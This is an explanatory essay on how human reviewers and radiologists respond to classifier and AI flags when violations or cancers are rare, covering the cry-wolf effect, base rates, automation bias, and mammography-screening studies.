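When violations are rare, most of a classifier's flags are wrong. A reviewer who sees many false flags may take all flags less seriously, including the correct ones. Some discounting is sensible, since flags that are right 8% of the time deserve less weight than flags that are right 80% of the time. It becomes a problem if reviewers discount flags by the wrong amount or can no longer pick out the correct ones.

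### The cry-wolf effect

Much of the research on this question concerns alarms in aviation, industry and hospitals. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) explain in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low because they would rather have many false alarms than miss one emergency. People who keep hearing false alarms may trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz.

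Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance with an alarm from reliance on the absence of one. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. A moderator who has dismissed fifty flagged jokes has learned that flags are often wrong, but she has learned nothing about unflagged posts. If she then finds an unflagged death threat, she has a reason to read unflagged posts more closely but no new reason to doubt the flags. If her queue contains only flagged posts, she sees all of the classifier's false alarms and none of its misses, so every mistake she sees gives her a reason to doubt the flags.

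People may not keep the two lessons separate. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) examines whether they do. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites that paper and Breznitz's book to support the view that people tend to ignore a system with too many false alarms and may even respond worse to real emergencies. If so, false alarms do harm beyond reducing compliance.

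### Three ways to change precision

Experiments on flag accuracy are hard to compare because researchers often change more than one of the factors that affect precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on how well the classifier separates bad cases from legitimate ones, its threshold for flagging, and how common bad cases are.

The base rate alone can greatly change how often flags are correct. In the worked example, the same classifier's precision drops from 95% to 8.3% when the base rate falls from 50% to 0.5%. The share of targets among unflagged items also falls, from 9.5% to 0.05%. A reviewer who moves from a balanced training set to a live stream with few violations should therefore follow flags less and rely more on the absence of a flag.

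Precision can also rise for different reasons. The table shows three changes to the worked example that would each raise it from 8.3% to 30%.

| Change | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Base rate | Targets among unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Better classifier (d′ of 3.6 instead of 2.9) | 90% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1 in 1,970 |
| Stricter threshold | 70% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1 in 660 |
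| More violations in the stream | 90% | 5% | 2.3% | 1 in 400 |

Flags are equally reliable in each of the last three rows, but the absence of a flag is more reliable in some rows than in others. With the stricter threshold, the classifier misses three times as many violations as before. Reviewers who noticed only that flags had become more accurate might trust the whole system more, even though the absence of a flag had become less reliable.

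### A good aid and a poor one

Wiczorek and Meyer's own experiment varied an aid's discriminability (d′) and kept the base rate at 50%. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University did a simulated quality check, judging from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. They worked first alone and then with the aid, which showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green one for "pass". Both red and green cues were correct 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the rest. The students' own d′ averaged 1.8, between the better aid's 2.6 and the poorer aid's 1.05. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

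Wiczorek and Meyer compared the criterion each student used with cues to the one they used working alone. They measured compliance as how much a red cue relaxed the criterion, and reliance as how much a green cue tightened it.

| Aid | Feedback | Compliance | Reliance | d′ with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct | yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% correct | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 70% correct | yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
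| 70% correct | no | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The students followed the less accurate aid less. Students with the better aid still did no better than the aid would have done alone, and without feedback they did not reliably do better than they had unaided. Students with the poorer aid did worse than they had without it. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people underuse good aids and overuse poor ones. They suspect that people treat the task as teamwork and so feel they should take some of the aid's advice and also contribute something themselves.

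However, the students who got feedback may have given the aids roughly the right weight on average. A right answer gained as many points as a wrong answer lost, so the best criterion was the one that maximised accuracy. If the aid's errors were independent of the students' own, the ideal shift in criterion was about 1.2 for the better aid and 0.5 for the poorer one. These students shifted by almost exactly those amounts. With shifts of that size, even the poorer aid should have raised their d′ from 1.8 to about 2.0, so they may have given the aids too much weight on some products and too little on others.

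The experiment cannot show whether compliance and reliance are separate, because its red and green cues were always equally accurate. Its worse aid was also far more precise than flags are in most queues for rare violations.

### Following a cue as often as it is right

People can adjust to an imperfect cue by following it about as often as it is right, which psychologists call probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied this in people responding to alarms of varying reliability, and Bailey (2015) worked out what it would mean for clinicians responding to patient-monitor alarms.

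Matching can cause avoidable errors. Suppose 70% of alarms are correct and a person has nothing else to go on. Following every alarm would be right 70% of the time, but following a random 70% of them would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

In the worked example's flag-only queue, 450 of the 5,425 flags are correct. Suppose a reviewer matches this rate by upholding 450 flags at random. On average, about 37 of them would be correct, so she would miss 413 violations and wrongly remove 413 harmless posts. If a miss counts as 10 points and a false alarm as 1, her expected loss is about 4,540 points, compared with 4,500 for dismissing every flag and 4,975 for upholding every flag. The expected loss from random matching is always between those of these two policies, so on average it can never beat the better one.

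But a reviewer can also uphold 450 flags because those posts look the worst to her. If she has the skill assumed in the example and her errors are independent of the classifier's, she would catch about 301 of the 450 flagged violations and wrongly remove about 149 posts. She upholds 8.3% of flags, the same share as a reviewer who picks 450 at random, so an organisation that tracks only this rate could not tell the two apart.

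Low compliance is therefore weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect. The evidence would be stronger if reviewers dismissed correct flags that they would have upheld had the classifier made fewer mistakes on other items, and if the extra misses outweighed the false alarms they avoided.

### Prompts and second opinions when targets are rare

Radiologists have used computer-aided detection for years, but with 5 cancers per 1,000 women and half a false mark per image, only about 1% of its marks are correct. Nishikawa and colleagues reported in 2012 that radiologists responded to only 30% of correct marks. That is low for software meant to catch what a radiologist has overlooked. But if radiologists had responded to a random 1% of marks, to match the software's precision, they would have responded to only about 1% of the correct ones, so they must have used their own judgement to choose among marks.

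A laboratory experiment varied both the threshold of a simulated aid and the base rate of targets. Twelve volunteers viewed displays of six patches of coloured dots, picked the patch most like a target and rated how sure they were. The aid marked either 80% of targets and 5% of other patches, or 95% of targets and 20% of other patches, so its sensitivity (d′) was the same at both thresholds. When half of the displays contained a target, the researchers put the precision of the marks at 94% for the stricter threshold and 83% for the more lenient one. When 10% of displays contained a target, they put it at 64% and about 35%.

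These large differences in precision had no detectable effect on how well the volunteers' ratings separated displays with and without a target. The volunteers may still have taken precision into account, because the researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which does not reflect shifts in how readily people report a target. The two aids were also equally good at distinguishing targets from non-targets, so even people who weighed each mark perfectly might have scored about the same with either. The low-prevalence effect appeared with or without an aid.

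Advice can also do harm when targets are rare. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example* registers an experiment from Jeremy Wolfe's laboratory, the seventh to use the Human-AI Collaboration Tester. Observers see arrays of coloured shapes and judge from the predominant colour whether each array is "bad". In half of the blocks, a simulated AI acts as a second reader. The observer answers first, and the AI's answer appears only if it differs. The observer may then change the original answer. The AI has a d′ of 2.2 and a fairly strict criterion of 0.5. Twelve observers were to complete blocks with base rates of 10%, 33%, 67% and 90%, with feedback throughout.

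The researchers predicted that the second reader would be less useful at low base rates because its comments would have low precision. In experiments 3 and 4, the second reader had improved people's performance when half of the cases were bad, but when only 10% were bad, people did significantly worse with it than alone. The registration lists experiment 7 as completed but gives no results.

Some arithmetic suggests how advice from the same AI could turn from helpful to harmful. The table shows how often the AI would be right when it disagrees with an observer who is equally skilled, has a neutral criterion and makes independent errors.

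| Observer's first answer | AI's opinion | AI right at a 50% base rate | AI right at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | bad | 68% | 19% |
| bad | not bad | 35% | 83% |

At a base rate of 50%, this observer should switch to "bad" when she answers "not bad" and the AI disagrees, and otherwise keep her answer. At 10%, she should switch only when she answers "bad" and the AI disagrees. The AI is still useful at 10%, but on different cases. If she kept switching from "not bad" to "bad" whenever the AI disagreed, she would do worse than if she had worked alone. This may be what went wrong in experiments 3 and 4, though other explanations are possible.

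### The same mammograms in screening and in an enriched set

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined how radiologists read mammograms when cancer is unusually common. They took 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three radiologists, who did not know the proportion of cancers, read the set without AI. After a six-week break, they read it again with a commercial program that scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. The researchers compared both rounds with the original screening decisions, which other radiologists had made without this program. In the original screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flagged it, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further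 tests.

| Reading | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Enriched set, without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Enriched set, with AI | 75% | 14% |

The program alone flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy mammograms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had set its threshold so that its false-alarm rate would match the average radiologist's in normal screening.

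Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. This greater willingness cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have left d′ about the same, whereas d′ calculated from these rates fell from 2.4 in the original screening to 1.3 in the enriched set without AI. Unlike the original readers, the study radiologists did not know the women's biopsy history or symptoms, which probably made the task harder.

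The second round bears more directly on compliance and reliance. In the enriched set, 95% of the program's flags were correct, but 118 of the 482 mammograms it did not flag (24%) came from women with cancer. At a base rate of 0.5%, only about 1 in 600 unflagged mammograms would come from a woman with cancer. The radiologists should therefore have been very willing to act on flags in this set and very reluctant to take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

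Nearly all of the readers' changes to their mammogram readings went from positive to negative. The first reading changed this way in 66 of 321 cases, and the second in 102 of 251. Only six changes across both readings went from negative to positive. Of the 168 changes to negative, 57, about a third, were wrong. A one-in-three chance of cancer is far more than enough to justify a recall, so as a group these changes were not worth making, even though most of them were correct.

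After discussion, the radiologists found 16 cancers with AI that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. Radiologists do not always read an image the same way twice, so some of these changes would have happened without AI, but ordinary inconsistency would hardly have been so one-sided. The radiologists had also flagged so many mammograms the first time that the program had fewer chances to turn a negative into a positive. One plausible explanation for the rest is that they trusted the program when it flagged nothing, as would have been justified in normal screening.

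### Flags from a program and flags from a colleague

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women during routine screening. If any of them flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion on whether to recall the woman. This makes it possible to compare how people treated the program's flags and other radiologists' flags at a realistic base rate.

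*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports how many flagged women were recalled after discussion and how many of the recalled women had cancer. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers found divided by the number of flagged mammograms, including those of women who were not recalled.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
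|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

After discussion, women were recalled about three times as often when one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had. Yet AI-only flags led to about twice as many cancers being found per flag as flags from one radiologist. When neither the AI nor the other radiologist agreed with a radiologist's flag, it led to a cancer being found about as often as screening a random woman from the trial.

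The 22% figure covers only the 86 women whom the radiologists recalled after discussion, so it does not establish that they should have recalled many more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Those 86 may have been the ones whose mammograms also looked worrying to a person, and the other 1,800 could have had a much lower rate of cancer. But even a 1% rate among them would mean 18 missed cancers, nearly as many as the 19 found.

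Only later cancer diagnoses could show how many cancers the discussion missed. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to examine those diagnoses once enough time had passed. They also acknowledged that the lower recall rate need not reflect mistrust, because the program may flag signs less obvious to a radiologist. The data are consistent with distrust of AI, but also with radiologists judging each image on what they could see in it.

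Flags can be worthwhile even when reviewers act on very few of them. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a mammography service that added an AI-assisted review to its usual two readings. Over three phases, the program flagged about 2,600 cases for review. The new procedure led to 70 more recalls and 24 more cancers detected, or roughly one extra cancer for every 109 flags. Reviewers evidently set aside the great majority of the flags, but the extra recalls were much more likely than ordinary ones to find cancer.

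The service also raised the program's threshold before the final phase to keep the workload manageable. The share of cases flagged for extra review fell from about 11% to 7.4%. The stricter threshold should have made a larger share of the remaining flags correct, but it should also have caused the program to miss some cancers.

### When people barely respond to accuracy

People can sometimes respond to an AI's accuracy without knowing how accurate it is. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) describes an experiment that varied the AI's accuracy.

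Participants judged whether faces were real or synthetic with help from an AI that was right 10%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the time. They agreed with the AI least at 10% accuracy and most at 90%, so they could tell to some extent from its answers how accurate it was.

People still made poor use of the most accurate AI, averaging only 63% correct when it was right 90% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on one face in three and guessed on the rest would do about as well. The AI that was right 10% of the time could have been just as useful, because there were only two possible answers and someone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 90% of the time.

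In Song and Wolfe's study, by contrast, the accuracy of the warnings made no measurable difference. Licensed drivers watched short dashcam videos and looked for hazards that called for an immediate response. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and in the block with warnings, a series of beeps accompanied 80% of the videos. The beeps helped people locate hazards faster, even when they sounded up to half a second early or a tenth of a second late. People still used the beeps even though some hazards came without them.

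The second experiment introduced false alarms. Only half of the videos contained a hazard, and 48 new drivers heard beeps on half of the trials. The warnings were correct 80% of the time for one group and 50% of the time for the other, which was no better than chance because half of the videos contained a hazard. When a hazard was present, neither group responded faster or more accurately than without warnings, and a Bayesian analysis supported the conclusion that the warnings had no effect.

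The drivers were right to ignore the worthless warnings. They also ignored the better ones, which looks like a cry-wolf effect, but they had little room to improve because they already located about 93% of hazards correctly. The sound still had some effect, since drivers reported that there was no hazard sooner after a false warning than when they had heard nothing.

The contrast between the two experiments fits the idea that false alarms reduce compliance and misses do not. However, the base rate also fell from 100% to 50% when the false alarms appeared, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect. Some earlier driving studies found that people responded less to warnings that were less reliable, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

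Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter as well as the rate. In several of the studies where people tolerated false alarms, they had eight or fewer in a session, whereas the drivers in Song and Wolfe's own study heard at least 20. If people stop tolerating false alarms after a certain number, reviewers could reach that number quickly, since a reviewer working through the worked example's flag-only queue would see 20 false flags in about the first 22 items.

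The reason for a false alarm may matter too. Studies that Song and Wolfe cite found that drivers kept more trust in a warning system when they could see why it had sounded, for instance because a situation looked dangerous but turned out to be harmless. By analogy, a moderator might lose less trust in a classifier when it wrongly flags a post that quotes a slur to condemn it than when it wrongly flags a holiday photo, even though both errors would lower its precision equally.

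## Why do reviewers accept wrong flags and overlook unflagged targets?

A reviewer who has learned to doubt flags can still follow the wrong ones. Reviewers who rely too much on a classifier may uphold a false flag or miss a target because the classifier did not mark it. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* calls the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission.

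Reviewers can make errors of omission even in a flag-only queue, because a flag can mark the wrong part of the right item. Suppose a classifier highlights a rude sentence near the top of a long post that contains a death threat further down. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted sentence will find it harmless, dismiss the flag, and miss the threat.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Complacency is checking a system's results less closely, or not at all, because the system has usually been right.

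A moderator with automation bias might read a whole post, think it is a joke, and remove it anyway because the classifier flagged it. A complacent moderator might approve an unflagged post without reading far enough to see that it contains a threat. Complacency can also lead a moderator to uphold a false flag without reading the post, so error counts rarely show whether automation bias or complacency caused a mistake. Eye tracking and search times are more informative because they show how much a person examined before deciding.

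*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) found one of the largest effects of wrong advice. In this experiment, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These differences include the benefit of correct suggestions, so they overstate the harm from wrong ones.

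### Prompts on mammograms with rare cancers

Two experiments at the University of Warwick in 2022 tested different ways in which a prompt can be wrong. Volunteers with no medical training learned to recognise a cancerous mass and then judged whether each of 1,000 mammograms contained one. Cancer was present in 100 of the mammograms, a base rate of 10%. Of those 100, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box somewhere else and 20 had no box. A box also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy mammograms. The volunteers got no feedback on their answers.

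The chance that a mammogram contained cancer was 10% overall, 26% if it had a box and 3% if it didn't. Only one box in five contained the cancer.

In one of the experiments, 20 volunteers completed two sessions. In one session, they saw the boxes from the start. In the other, they answered without boxes, then saw each mammogram again with its box, if it had one, and could change their answer.

When boxes were shown from the start, the volunteers missed 6% of the cancers inside a box but 29% of all cancers, which implies that they missed at least about 40% of the cancers outside a box. Misses were most common when there was no box at all. The same volunteers also raised more false alarms on healthy mammograms with a box than on those without one.

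These results do not show how many of the unmarked cancers the volunteers would have found unaided, because neither experiment included a session without prompts. People miss many rare targets even without prompts. The volunteers also did not have to say where the cancer was. When a box was in the wrong place, some of them may have answered "cancer" because of what was inside it, which would make misplaced boxes look less harmful than they were.

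When the boxes appeared only after a first answer, volunteers missed 21% of all cancers instead of 29%, with no reliable change in false alarms. The improvement came from mammograms with misplaced boxes. Their second answers took about half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so they can hardly have searched the image again. They may have taken the box as a sign that they had missed something. But they also missed 11% of the correctly boxed cancers, up from 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

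In the other experiment, people gave a first answer and then chose whether to see the box. They chose to see it for only 34% of mammograms, about as often for healthy ones as for those with cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when boxes were visible from the start, but their false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. Some of these volunteers may have put little effort into the task, since about 14% of all answers came too quickly to be genuine and were discarded.

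### Ending the search early

A mark can also make people stop searching too soon. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Moher in which some displays contained a conspicuous object that was never the target. When it appeared, people answered sooner that there was no target, and they missed more targets.

In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe used red circles to imitate the marks of computer-aided detection. The circles sometimes marked the wrong item, and when they did, people more often missed a target elsewhere. People also looked at less of the display when it contained circles, although their response times did not show the usual signs of quitting the search early.

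Moher and colleagues then tested whether the effect depends on how accurate the marks are. They analysed data from 163 people, nearly all recruited online, who looked for a slightly misshapen T among L shapes on a background that resembled breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a target. One group saw no circles. In the other two groups, every display with a target had one red circle, which marked the target 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. Half of the displays without a target also had a circle. Participants weren't told how accurate the circles were and got no feedback after the practice trials.

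| Measure | No circles | Circles on 75% of targets | Circles on 25% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Targets found when circled | – | 89% | 84% |
| Targets found when the circle was elsewhere | – | 42% | 62% |
| Time to answer "absent" correctly, with a circle | – | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to answer "absent" correctly, without a circle | 4.4 s | 3.5 s | 4.4 s |

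The better circles helped overall, but when they were in the wrong place, people found only 42% of the targets, compared with 63% for people with no circles. Misplaced circles affected a quarter of the targets in this group and accounted for nearly two-thirds of its misses.

Most of the reduction in search time did not depend on a circle being present. When a display had no circle, people with the better circles still answered "absent" almost a second sooner than the unaided group. When it had one, they answered about a quarter of a second sooner still. They seem to have searched less thoroughly in general, as a complacent reviewer would.

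Some of this was sensible, because once people with the better circles had seen that the circled item was not a target, the chance of a target elsewhere was 20%, well below the one in three that the unaided group faced. For people with the poorer circles, it was 43%. (Moher and colleagues give 12.5% and 37.5%, but these are shares of all displays with a circle, including those where it marked the target.) Participants' own estimates were roughly right, averaging 23% and 37%. After finding that a circle was wrong, people with the poorer circles should have searched longer than the unaided group, but they did not reliably do so.

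Moher's irrelevant object caused early quitting but the poorer circles did not, and the reason for this difference is less clear. Moher and colleagues point out that a circle is a reasonable place to start a search even if it marks only a quarter of targets, whereas the irrelevant object could only have drawn attention involuntarily. The object may also have been more eye-catching than a thin red circle.

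The results might differ when targets are rarer. In a 2012 experiment by Russell and Kunar, people answered faster when there was no cue than when a cue marked a harmless item. Most of the data came from displays with a base rate of 2%. When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner if there is no cue than if a cue marks the wrong item.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the share of the breast they fixated on fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, while the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Half of the 150 women in the test set had cancer. Searching less of the image is a good use of time if the AI usually points to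 the right places, but it makes radiologists more likely to overlook what the AI misses.

### When the AI misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI program. The researchers had selected the mammograms so that the program missed the cancer in 14 and wrongly flagged another 14.

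The readers' median hit rate for cancers that the program missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But they did better on the healthy mammograms that the program wrongly flagged, clearing 21% of them without AI and 39% with it.

A false flag may have helped readers reach the right answer by showing a low suspicion score, which could reassure those already worried about the same spot. The program scored each marked region from 0 to 100 and displayed marks with scores as low as 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with three marks, the highest scored at 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The AI could also have caused both changes by making readers less willing to recall women in general, as seems to have happened in the enriched Swedish test set.

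Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less when the program missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without AI. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But the difference is less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. That seems small for such a large drop in detection, so the readers may also have given less weight to what they did see.

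The readers had little experience with AI support. No comparison group read the mammograms twice without AI, so some of the change may come from reading the same cases again.

### Advice that is only slightly wrong

Small AI mistakes are harder to notice. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues studied such mistakes in an experiment published in *European Radiology* in 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, half of them malignant, first alone and later with AI. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category on a scale like BI-RADS.

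That gave 60 altered ratings for each radiologist, or 360 in total. In half of these cases, the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making a decision, and they followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36%). In the other half, they judged the examination first and then saw the rating, and they changed a correct judgement to match the wrong rating in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

The two rates measure different things. The 36% probably includes some errors that the AI did not cause, because a radiologist who sees its rating first might have made the same mistake without it. The 34% counts only reversals of correct judgements. The radiologists' unaided accuracy was about 86% on the examinations with unaltered ratings. If their first judgements in the 180 cases were equally accurate, about 155 were correct, and the radiologists reversed about 39% of those after seeing the AI's rating.

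The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice most often. They did so in 42% of cases when the AI's advice came first, compared with 30% for the most experienced, but each group had only two radiologists. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both kinds of error. Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that the high share of wrong ratings makes the experiment a poor guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary screening.

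### Wrong opinions from an AI and from a colleague

People do not always accept an AI's mistakes more readily than a person's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. For each woman, the second reader saw boxes drawn either by an AI program or by one of five other radiologists, assigned at random. The boxes looked the same, and the second reader knew who had drawn them in only half of the cases. The second reader could accept, remove or add boxes, and made the final decision.

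Sossavi and colleagues found that the final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist read first. But when they held constant whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Most of this advantage came from reviewers rejecting the AI's false flags.

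The two results are compatible because the AI made more mistakes than the radiologists to begin with. The researchers set its threshold to match the radiologists' hit rate, but at that threshold it wrongly flagged 28.5% of healthy cases, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists. The second readers were better at correcting the AI's mistakes than the radiologists', but not by enough to make up the difference.

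Sossavi and colleagues suggest that readers examined the AI's opinions more sceptically. Another possibility is that its mistakes were easier to recognise. About 11% of its false flags marked macrocalcifications, and another 8% marked tissue in which two radiologists later saw nothing unusual. The odds ratio accounts for whether the first reading was wrong, but not for how obvious the mistake was. One author works for Hera-MI, the company that makes the program.

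The first readers, human and AI together, wrongly flagged 394 breasts, and the second readers judged 201 of them positive. The second readers found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed. They also dismissed 13 of the 316 correct flags, all 13 of them from the AI. They may have been more sceptical of the AI even when it was right, although in six of the 13 cases they did not know whether a human or the AI had drawn the boxes.

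### How one reviewer can make both errors

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies contrast automation bias with algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information from an algorithm. The same person can show both, accepting many wrong flags and dismissing many correct ones.

In the worked example, a reviewer who uses the criterion that maximises accuracy in the flag-only queue catches 55% of the flagged targets and upholds 1.4% of the false flags, or about 70. Suppose that she also counts each flag as extra evidence and relaxes her criterion by 0.5, close to the shift that Wiczorek and Meyer measured with their poorer aid. She would then uphold about 220 false flags, three times as many, and would still dismiss about 120 of the 450 correct ones. The flag changes her decision only on items near her criterion. She would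 still dismiss a flag on a violation that looks clearly harmless to her, but she might uphold one on a harmless post that she was already unsure about.

The results from real readers fit this account. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false flags on macrocalcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. Most of the cancers they wrongly dismissed were small masses or subtle asymmetries, which presumably did not look alarming enough for the AI's flag to change their minds. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a similar result from a pathology experiment, in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

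The effect of a flag also depends on when it appears. A reviewer who has already made a decision has a reason to defend it, which protects her from some wrong flags but can also lead her to reject correct ones. When the boxes appeared later, the Warwick volunteers missed fewer of the cancers with misplaced boxes but more of the correctly boxed ones. The protection is limited, though. Pesapane's radiologists often abandoned correct judgements when the AI disagreed.

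Finally, a flag that marks a location affects where reviewers look as well as what they conclude. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports that radiologists who consulted incorrect suggestions reached a wrong diagnosis 72% of the time, and that the pattern was especially clear for the breast that the suggestion concerned. If a classifier is right to flag an item but marks the wrong place in it, a reviewer may check that spot, correctly find it harmless and stop there. She then wrongly dismisses the flag because she relied too much on the marked location.

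## How well do reviewers judge what a flag is worth?

Reviewers make some bad decisions about flags because they misjudge how often flags are correct. In the worked example, 8.3% of the flags are correct. A reviewer who thinks the figure is 90% will uphold too many flags, and one who thinks it is 1% will dismiss too many, even if both read every item carefully. Researchers study these beliefs by asking people to estimate probabilities, or by measuring how far people shift their answers towards an AI's.

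### Base-rate neglect and the inverse fallacy

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues illustrate it in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* with an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Recruiters read an impressive CV and predict that the candidate will stay in a management job for at least three years, without considering what share of managers stay that long.

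People can make this mistake by starting from the assumption that all the possibilities are equally likely. In the worked example, they would start with a 50% chance that an item is a violation, instead of 0.5%. Bayes' rule then puts the chance that a flagged item is a violation at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%.

Reviewers can also mistake the hit rate for precision. A reviewer who hears that the classifier flags 90% of violations may conclude that a flagged post has a 90% chance of being a violation. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy, because it confuses the chance of a flag given a violation with the chance of a violation given a flag. Either mistake makes the flag look more than ten times as reliable as it is. Both would do little harm on the balanced test set described earlier, where precision is 95%.

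Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that over-reliance on AI is a form of base-rate neglect, in which people treat the system's hit rate as the answer and ignore what else they know. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no new data. They cite older research in which people who learned that a piece of evidence was unreliable became less confident in their prediction but did not move it towards the base rate. A moderator who hears that a classifier is poor might likewise feel less sure about a flagged post without considering that only one flagged post in twelve is a violation.

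### Estimating the chance of cancer without an image

Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, tested such beliefs by asking 28 radiologists, recruited at two annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America, to judge 20 mammograms each without seeing them. For each mammogram, a screen showed whether computer-aided detection (CAD) software had flagged cancer, along with the software's hit rate (95% or 100%), its false-alarm rate (from 5% to 95%) and the share of women with cancer (0.5% or 5%). The screen gave every rate both as a fraction and as a count, such as 5 in 1,000, because some clinicians find counts easier. The radiologists then moved a slider to show how likely they thought cancer was.

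The radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average. The correct answers under Bayes' rule average about 5%, so the average estimate must have been around 35%. In a second experiment, 25 people without medical training overestimated by 37 points.

Radiologists' estimates did not vary reliably with the prevalence of cancer, but Branch and colleagues argue that base-rate neglect is only part of the explanation. They compared a statistical model that used all four pieces of information with one that left out prevalence. The two models differed, when they should have been indistinguishable if people had simply ignored prevalence. A similar comparison showed that the inverse fallacy did not fully explain the estimates either.

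When the software catches every cancer, a negative result means that there is no cancer, whatever the prevalence. Radiologists still gave estimates above zero for the chance of cancer in these cases. Neither assuming a 50% base rate nor committing the inverse fallacy explains this error, since both would lead to the right answer.

Branch and colleagues identify two other sources of error. People gave too much weight to the software's verdict, and they considered its false-alarm rate only when the verdict was positive. Ignoring the false-alarm rate after a negative verdict can add little error in these problems, because the correct answer is then never above 5%, whatever the rate. The slider may also account for some of the overestimation, because when most correct answers are close to zero, even random errors will mostly be too high. However, the lay participants rated their confidence at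 71% on average, which Branch and colleagues take as a sign that these participants were not just guessing.

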